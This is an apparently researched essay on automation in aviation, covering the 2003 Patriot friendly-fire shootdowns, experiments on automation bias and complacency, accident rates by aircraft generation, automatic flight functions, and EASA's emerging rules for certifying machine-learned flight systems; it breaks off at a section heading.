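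How much a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on both what is in the sky and how well the system classifies objects. The Army could have told crews before the war that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber enemy missiles. Instead, according to the Ministry of Defence, their training focused on recognising generic threats, not identifying false alarms.

### How supervision becomes consent

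John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automation in air defence. In 2004 his laboratory reviewed the shootdowns for Major General Michael Vane, who had asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

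Hawley argues that once the system does the tracking and classifying, the operators mostly watch. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, as experiments have also found, and the operators get less practice at judging tracks themselves. When an alarm comes, they have about a minute to work out the situation, and most of their information comes from the system they are supposed to check.

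Only an expert operator is likely to see a reason to disagree with the system. But Hawley writes that after the 1991 war the Army gave Patriot less experienced crews and trained them less, with much of the training consisting of rote drills. A crew without grounds for refusing can do little except agree, which makes Patriot a "de facto fully automated system" even if someone has to press a button. Official policy required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience decision-makers were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

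Hawley's evidence comes from documents, interviews and observation, so it cannot establish how much more training would have helped. The Tornado shootdown fits his argument well. The Ministry of Defence called the Patriot crew "fully trained", but their training had taught them to trust the system. The F/A-18 shootdown fits less well, because the tactical director did not simply accept the system's judgement; he tried to keep the decision with people but misunderstood what his order would do. Hawley's argument also carries some weight because he had identified this kind of problem in a 1992 paper, more than a decade before the shootdowns.

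*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software. They left most evaluation by operators until the design was nearly complete, when it was too late to change much. Hawley makes the same criticism, and recalls an early control interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. But *Machine Failing* also suggests that more experienced crews would not have made the accidents much less likely, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the system. This seems too pessimistic about the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew needed only a reason to wait, which training on false alarms could have given them.

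### Would a missile have left time to think?

The case for automatic engagement is that some attacks leave no time for deliberation. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second covers 60 km in that time, and several may arrive together. Hawley accepts that operators who tried to approve every shot in a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

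Failing to fire can also lead to more deaths than firing by mistake. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error in the software, not a slow crew, but it shows how many people one missed missile can kill. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

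After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the order did no harm.

The need for a fast response is a good argument for automatic fire during a heavy ballistic-missile attack, but it is less convincing for the two engagements that went wrong, which each involved a single supposed missile in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, working IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft could largely have been worked out in advance, and would all have reduced the risk without slowing a crew's response. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode was that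 it was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. More options might have let crews keep automatic fire for mass attacks and require consent before firing on a lone track.

### What the Army changed

The British inquiry's recommendations dealt mainly with aircraft and airspace. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted the US military to fix Mode 4, connect its air-defence systems better, and give Patriot operators more oversight and control.

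The Army adopted part of this. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby, and should prevent an order to prepare from also being an order to fire.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had also added oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to question the system's classifications. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes similar to those in 2003. If Hawley is right about expertise, Weapon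 Safe can leave the final decision to an operator who may not have good grounds for making it.

Friendly aircraft remain at risk from other air-defence systems too. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another during a Houthi attack on its carrier group. The ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

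## The overall safety record and experiments on people who supervise automation

Accident reports cover flights that went wrong, so they can show how automation contributed to a crash, but not how many crashes the same equipment prevented or how well people usually supervise it. Accident rates over many millions of flights give some idea of the benefit. The best evidence on supervision comes from experiments in which researchers make the automation fail on purpose and count how many people notice.

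### Fatal accidents by generation of aircraft

The most detailed accident rates come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers most jet airliners that carry more than 40 passengers. Airbus sorts the aircraft into four generations by cockpit technology and averages each rate over ten years, because a single year has too few accidents to show a trend.

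| Generation | In service from | Technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, early A300 | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers | A300-600, later 737s | 0.14 | 2025 |
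| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | A320, A330, Boeing 777 | 0.04 | 2025 |

The fatal accident rate for generation 4 aircraft is about a sixtieth of the rate for generation 1, but the two figures are more than forty years apart. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer because they flew in the same decade, and generation 3's rate was three and a half times generation 4's. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025. If automation explained the whole gap between generations 3 and 4, it would have prevented about two fatal accidents that year.

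Airbus has an interest in this result, since it introduced the first generation 4 airliner and its aircraft made 79% of that generation's flights in 2025. Two of its choices also favour generation 4. It counts the 737 MAX in generation 3, which is consistent with its definitions but puts both MAX crashes there. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 in India, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

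These choices change the size of the gap, but the newer aircraft still have the lower rate. A rough estimate from Airbus's traffic figures is that each generation made about 150 million flights in the ten years. On that estimate, moving the MAX crashes to generation 4 and adding the 787 would raise generation 4's rate to about 0.06 and lower generation 3's to about 0.13, which is still about twice as high.

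The airlines' association IATA recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Eight were fatal, as AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* also reports. That is 0.21 fatal accidents per million flights, more than twice Airbus's figure of 0.09 for the same year. The two organisations count differently, so their rates are not comparable.

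### What else changed

Engines became more reliable and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Airlines also began to train crews to work together and question each other's decisions, and this training became standard practice in the 1980s. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Airlines that can afford the newest aircraft may also spend more on maintenance and training.

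The equipment's effect is clearer when accidents are separated by type. From generation 2 to generation 3 aircraft, the rate of fatal accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell by 87%. Airbus attributes much of this to better navigation displays and to a system that warns of terrain ahead but relies on the pilot to respond.

Airbus's *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 91% from third-generation to fourth-generation airliners, and that the fourth generation had no such accident in the last decade. It credits envelope protection, in which computers limit what pilots can do. This is the best statistical evidence for such limits, but Airbus's definition of loss of control excludes accidents caused mainly by the failure or malfunction of a system, including one that results from the system's design. A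 crash caused by the automation itself might therefore be counted in a different category.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even if automation prevents many more accidents than it causes, someone usually has to deal with the cases it can't handle. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make this job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

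Designers often automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had less practice. An experienced operator makes a few smooth adjustments, but someone out of practice may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the plant or the correction is causing the trouble.

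Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation, which the pilots of Air France 447 had only seconds to form. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the person monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they are made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot near Amsterdam did when it kept raising the aircraft's nose as its speed fell. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

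She also worried about the next generation of operators. Those who supervised the first automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, but their successors would not. The most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, might therefore need the largest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and her knowledge of industry, and did not test it herself. Later experiments support much of it but complicate her claims about monitoring and skill loss.

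### Watching automation that rarely changes

Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined how people monitor automation when they also have other work. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while the automation was meant to detect and correct system faults. The participants had to catch the faults it missed.

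For some participants, the automation always caught the same share of faults. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with consistent automation were detecting substantially fewer of the faults the automation missed than the other group was.

An earlier report from the same laboratory, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. There were 16 faults in every 10 minutes, and the automation caught either 14 or 9 of them. After 40 minutes, participants whose automation varied in reliability were detecting more than 80% of the faults it missed, but those whose automation was consistent never reached that level. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the consistent-automation group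 improved but did not catch up.

It made no significant difference whether the consistent automation missed two faults every ten minutes or seven. People apparently stopped checking because the automation behaved predictably, even when it performed poorly.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it very well, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that, at least over half an hour, competing work was more of a problem than an inability to keep watching. Pilots nearly always have competing work, and the Uber operator in Tempe had distracted herself.

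### Errors with and without an automated aid

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system, or to miss what it fails to report, despite other available evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by comparing people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a study of the same design, gives the detailed results.

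Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. On six events it gave no announcement, and on six others it gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told these participants that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The average numbers of correct responses were:

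| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while those without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one person followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

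People with the automated aid did better overall than people without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where the aid failed. The published paper's abstract says that people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of those twelve events. If each error on them did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good.

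### What airline pilots remember how to do

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off, but the group still flew well by hand. During arrivals without either system, the pilots left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

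Partial automation sometimes gave worse results than none. When the pilots steered by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed while abandoning a landing and climbing away in 12 of 32 cases. When they also controlled the thrust themselves and had no flight director, they did so in two of 32. The pattern was similar but weaker during arrivals. The researchers suspected that the pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

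The pilots had more trouble with the mental work that computers normally do than with flying by hand. None of them ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone. When they had to, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced instrument faults, including one that made every airspeed reading false. The pilots had more difficulty recognising such faults than flying by hand.

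An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With full automation, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more when using automation also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Because the study had only 16 pilots, this is only weak evidence that staying mentally involved preserves these skills.

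The study had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers with less automation, so it cannot measure how much skill these pilots had lost. It does suggest that Bainbridge was more right about mental skills than about hand-flying. Other evidence on hand-flying is less reassuring. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing from the basic instruments. The amount of practice and training significantly affected their performance.

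### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers often describe automation by the stage of a task it takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. Automation can have more or less independence within each stage. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces an influential ten-step scale of this independence from 1978. At step 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at step 6 it acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to those two steps.

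A higher degree of automation means that the system handles a later stage of the task, acts more independently, or both. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects people. More automation improved performance as long as the automation worked. People with more automation coped worse when it failed, and they understood the situation less well. These harms were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and chose the action.

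This may help explain why terrain warnings have been so successful. They analyse the situation and leave the choice of action to the pilot, who remains involved. But there were only 18 experiments, and their tasks differed considerably. The result also doesn't mean that designers should always limit automation to warnings, because envelope protection acts by itself and has a good record.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He cites surgical robots, which automate a great deal but give the surgeon finer control. Well-chosen examples show that designers can combine high automation with human control, but not how often they can do so when the computer has to act within seconds. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags, leave no time for a person to intervene.

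### Air traffic controllers and doctors

Air traffic controllers have reported problems similar to those found in the laboratory. Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, North America, Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law, and described the results on allAfrica in August 2026. The controllers reported complacency, overreliance on automation and fading manual skills. When the automation failed, their workload rose just when they needed those skills.

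Most of the controllers also said that their systems did not work together and that they used unofficial workarounds. According to Hendrikse, these workarounds had led to incidents in which aircraft came too close together. The respondents did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it. People can hardly supervise a function they do not know exists, as the first MAX crews found.

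These are controllers' own reports, and Hendrikse's article does not give the number of respondents. She began her research partly because South African general aviation accidents had risen 69% in 2021–2022. That increase is weak evidence against automation, because the pandemic had reduced flying the year before and general aviation consists largely of private and other light aircraft.

Medicine offers better measurements of people using AI. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With an AI aid, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias, or fewer than two errors per 100 readings, while the aid had eliminated about nine. As in the student experiment, the aid introduced a new kind of error but improved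 the overall result.

### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Most of these experiments differ from real cockpits in ways that could matter, since the students had little training and nobody could die if they missed a gauge. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, found both complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots of highly automated aircraft also tended to "remember" indications they had expected but that had not appeared. Investigators therefore have reason to check a crew's account against the flight recorder.

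The failure rates are even less realistic. In the 1992 experiment, the better automation missed a fault every five minutes on average, more than a million times the rate the FAA allows for a "major" failure on an airliner. Pilots may never see a particular fault in their careers, so they have even less reason to expect it than the participants did. But airline cockpits have alarms for many failures, and crews rehearse some of them in simulators. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people check automation less once they rely on it, but we can't use their error rates to predict how often airline pilots will miss a failure.

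### Which remedies worked

Varying the automation's reliability had a large effect in the laboratory, but no airline would make its equipment fail more often to keep pilots alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting such equipment. Handing a task back to the person from time to time is safer. In another experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control. People did better on some of the other tasks in the meantime and no worse on the returned task afterwards. But the benefit shrank with practice, and a ten-minute break is too short to show much about skills that pilots have not used for months.

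Skitka tested several simpler remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions, and displaying the word "verify" with each instruction made no significant difference. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. The second person in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, so someone whose only job is to watch might do better.

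Reminding people of their responsibility has not worked well either. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may reflect the kind of pilots they were. BrainFacts reports that in hiring, too, telling people that the final decision was theirs did not reduce their reliance on an AI tool.

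Regular manual practice is a sensible remedy for lost skills, and Haslbeck and colleagues' results support it. But they compared pilots who already differed in experience, so practice may not explain the whole difference in skill. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer, since turning off the autopilot mainly exercises the skills they retain best.

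Changing what the system shows people looks more promising. In the hiring research, people relied less on the AI when it rated candidates on several factors instead of giving one overall score. In the knee study, the researchers examined how the AI's errors misled clinicians and then adjusted the model to reduce the opportunities for this.

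## Automatic and machine-learned flight functions today, and the rules for approving them

People who supervise automation sometimes miss a failure or respond too late, so some aircraft now have functions that act when the pilot does not. Automatic ground-collision avoidance pulls a fighter out of a dive, and Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. Embraer's automatic take-off system is designed for routine use, to raise the nose more consistently than pilots do. All three use conventional software. Machine-learned functions are harder to approve because the usual evidence for flight software does not exist for a trained network.

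### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn because blood drains from the head, and a spoken warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. The system repeatedly calculates the path a recovery would follow if it began at that moment and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

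By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 m of height each second, and a 5 g pull-up uses about another 210 m. If rolling level takes one second, the computer has to start the recovery about 335 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position. The designers wanted it to act only after a competent pilot would have pulled up, since pilots would soon switch off a system that interrupted deliberate low flying.

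A pilot can cancel a recovery by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) by holding down a switch on the stick. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system recovered his aircraft while his instructor was telling him to pull up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots. When the system activates needlessly, the aircraft usually climbs, rather than diving as the 737 MAX did after needless MCAS commands.

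### Autoland's first real emergency

The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, for the single-engine Piper M600. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button, or it can start automatically if the pilot seems incapacitated. It selects a runway based on length, wind, weather and fuel, flies there, and transmits its planned actions to controllers in a synthetic voice. It then lands and stops the engine. A pilot can cancel it with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

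Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, to an airport near Denver lost cabin pressure. It carried two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on oxygen masks and Autoland engaged automatically. They let it continue because they were in cloud over mountains, in icing conditions, with an unexplained fault, and because the system was all-or-nothing. The aircraft landed safely.

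Autoland reported by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious. The computer had inferred their condition from other signs, much as the A320 at Warsaw inferred a landing from the load on its wheels. This time the mistake did no harm because the pilots could have taken over at any moment, but for the same reason the flight was an incomplete test of a system meant for people who can't fly.

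### Embraer's automatic take-off

Embraer announced on 30 November 2026 that Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, had certified the company's automatic takeoff system for the E195-E2, a regional jet. The crew line up the aircraft, arm the system and set the thrust. They also remain responsible for keeping the aircraft straight on the runway, according to AVweb's *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. The computers raise the nose and control pitch and bank during the initial climb. The title of New Atlas' *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff* therefore overstates what the system does.

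Pilots raise the nose slightly differently from one another at takeoff, so airlines have to allow extra runway for the variation, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl. A more repeatable manoeuvre needs a smaller allowance, which lets the aircraft take off heavier. Embraer has estimated that automatic takeoff could let an E2 leaving London City Airport fly 350 nautical miles further, according to AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*.

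Pilots cancel Embraer's automatic takeoff system by pulling back to raise the nose. "If you try to rotate it, the system will disengage," an Embraer executive says in FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*. This is a much better override than the one at Nagoya, where pushing the column did not disengage the autopilot. But pilots normally pull back during takeoff, so they may disconnect the system out of habit, and Embraer planned only half a day of classroom training.

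The system also returns control to the pilot after any single failure. If the airline has loaded the aircraft on the assumption that rotation will be automatic, the pilot would then have to rotate it by hand with less runway to spare. Regulators therefore need to consider disengagement as carefully as normal performance. AVweb reports that ANAC's staff did watch crosswind tests and assess how the pilots responded.

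Existing rules assumed that a pilot would raise the nose, so ANAC added a special condition for the new system in September 2026. The FAA proposed its own in October. According to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2* (2026), the largest expected error in the speed at which the nose rises must not lengthen the take-off by more than 1% of the distance in the flight manual, or 15 m for a 1,500 m take-off. If an engine fails, the error must not lengthen the take-off at all.

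The system has no record in airline service yet. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) notes that Embraer's announcement did not say when the system would enter service or how much runway or payload it would save. Embraer says it refined the control law in "thousands" of simulated take-offs. Engineers often tune a hand-written control law this way without machine learning, and it remains a formula they can read.

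### What a trained network lacks

The learned functions that developers propose for civil aircraft mostly interpret images. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing and the detection of other aircraft among its examples. Military tests have gone further. In 2022 and 2023, machine-learned programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 21 flights that included mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the programs off, but the US defence research agency DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

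Developers of airliner software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. They write down what a function must do, divide this into more detailed requirements, and write code for each one. They then test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests run. If a piece of code doesn't trace back to any requirement, either the code is unnecessary or a requirement is missing.

A network that finds runways in camera images can have a clear overall requirement, such as locating the runway's corners to within a few pixels. But its numerical weights, perhaps millions of them, are set by training, and engineers can't trace one weight's value of 0.37, rather than 0.36, back to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. The program does the same multiplications for almost every image, so one test can run all the code and still show very little about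 how the network will handle the next image.

The European regulator, EASA, therefore proposed "learning assurance" in a concept paper of March 2024. This approach moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. A manufacturer would have to show that its data were correct and representative, and that the network performed well enough on data not used in training. The whole system would still have to meet its requirements.

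### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing alone cannot show that the most critical functions fail rarely enough. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 5%, so *T* must be at least ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ.

The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, so the test would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to fly that many. If one failure occurred, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours. For a major failure, with a limit of one in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer would need only 300,000 hours, which a hundred aircraft could fly in a year.

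Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing ordinary software cannot feasibly show that it is reliable enough for life-critical use. Regulators rely instead on development assurance, which is harder to apply to a learned component, and testing such a component is no easier. Retraining also produces a different network, so the hours spent testing the earlier one count for less.

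Simulators can run for billions of hours, but they cover only the situations that someone has thought to include. A simulator built from the supplier's list of failures for the Qantas 72 air-data unit would not have produced the repeated spikes, however long it ran.

### What a proof about a network covers

Mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range, including those that testing would miss. The best-known system checked this way is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions. Its designers had calculated a table of the best advice for each combination of distance, direction and speed, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each.

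Each of these neurons adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we know which neurons are passing on zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one at a time. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, tests a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary, so it can often rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

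Reluplex proved, for example, that for inputs within stated ranges, one network would always advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. It also found an input that made a different network break the rule being tested. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they often answer only narrow questions, such as whether slight changes to one image can change the label the network gives it.

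The proofs about ACAS Xu mostly concerned a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed the advice instantly and another aircraft that flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. A proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove, so it can leave the same kind of gap as an inadequate specification. The problem is worse for camera images, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of every picture that contains a runway.

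### A monitor that takes over

A manufacturer can also limit the harm an unproved network can do. Suppose a learned controller is flying a delivery drone at 20 metres per second towards a wall. A simple hand-written controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 m, to stop the drone. If the changeover takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 m. A monitor that switches to the simple controller at 50 m will therefore prevent a collision whatever the network does, and engineers can approve both the monitor and the simple controller by the usual methods. Automatic ground-collision avoidance does much the same for a human pilot.

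This depends on a reliable measurement of the distance and on a safe alternative. A landing network can misjudge the runway's position in a camera image, so the monitor needs another source of position data, such as satellite navigation. But if that source is accurate enough to check the network, the aircraft may not need the network to land. The monitor can also take over when nothing is wrong.

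### Limits on operating conditions

EASA also wants manufacturers to define a learned component's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may work. For a landing camera, these might be daylight, visibility above 5 km and certain types of runway. Some limits depend on others, so the maximum crosswind might be lower on a wet runway. The training and test data must represent these conditions, and the operator must monitor the data the system receives in service.

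*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a written rule can at least show that it arose under conditions the manufacturer had declared. This is much weaker evidence, because a network can be wrong even on a clear day at a permitted runway. It is still useful, because the declared conditions exclude many unfamiliar situations in advance.

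### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share decisions with people:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information (1A) or helps to choose an action (1B) | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Decides and acts within a fixed division of tasks | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
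| 2B | Decides and acts within a division of tasks that can change during the flight | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors it remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

Under the 2024 paper, EASA would at first accept networks trained on labelled data only where, broadly, a failure could be no worse than "major". That excludes the functions for which testing would take millions or billions of hours. The network must also be "frozen" at approval, so it cannot keep learning in service. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its later proposed rules also restrict criticality at first and forbid learning in service.

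EASA published that proposal on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. It prepares for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public could comment until March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Until EASA finishes this work, manufacturers have guidance on its likely requirements but no final rules on AI.

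The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. Halldale quotes it as saying that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and that AI must meet the same standards as any other system. Pilots have jobs at stake, and hand-written automation can already limit their commands, so this objection is weaker than their objection to systems that nobody can inspect after a failure. Investigators would find a learned decision far harder to reconstruct than the two data spikes on Qantas 72.

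### What counts as an override?

At Level 2, EASA requires that the user keep full oversight and be able to override the system's actions at any time. The user also remains accountable. A manufacturer might still have argued that MCAS met these requirements because pilots could cut its power, although doing so did not undo the trim it had already applied.

EASA's more recent guidance comes closer to addressing that problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) calls for a workable human role that includes alerting, override and recovery, and says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. A manufacturer could answer by testing crews with all the alarms a false reading would set off, which Boeing had not done before the MAX entered service.

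In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA's first concept paper had divided Level 3 into 3A systems, which a person could override, and 3B systems, which a person could not, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*.

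*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight in the new paper. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. That person would face a sudden handover like the one the crew of Air France 447 failed to manage, possibly knowing even less about what had happened beforehand. Under delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the first. This avoids relying on human attention, but the monitoring system can catch only the dangers its designers equipped it to detect.

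According to the same essay, EASA would consider lowering the required assurance by one level if a system made flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable, since strict rules can also keep life-saving equipment out of aircraft. But a manufacturer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had flown much, and might be too optimistic, as Boeing was about pilots' reactions.

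### The FAA and the joint standard

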